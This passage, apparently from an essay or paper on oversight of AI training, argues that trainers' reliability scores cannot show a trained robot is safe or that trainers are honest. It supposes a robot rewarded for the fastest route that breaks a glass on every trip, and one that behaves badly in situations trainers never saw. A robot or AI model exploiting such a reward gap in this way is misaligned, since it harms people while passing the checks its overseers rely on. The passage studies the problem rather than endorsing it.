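A trainer's high reliability score cannot show that the trained system is safe. Suppose a trainer has answered 300 checked questions without a mistake, and one in 1,000 of the robot's moves is dangerous. There is a 74% chance that none of the 300 questions involved a dangerous move, so the record may contain no evidence of how well the trainer judges them. Even correct labels cover only the situations that trainers have seen, and the robot may behave badly in others.

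A reliability score also cannot establish that a trainer is honest, because a trainer can earn trust on ordinary items and lie about a few. Steinhardt and colleagues use the manager's own ratings to find the honest group, which makes the manager's judgement the standard for honesty.

Every reliability score measures agreement with some standard, whether that is the reward, the other trainers or the person who wrote the gold questions. If all the trainers follow instructions to approve the fastest route to the sink, they can all score 100% even if the robot breaks a glass on every trip.
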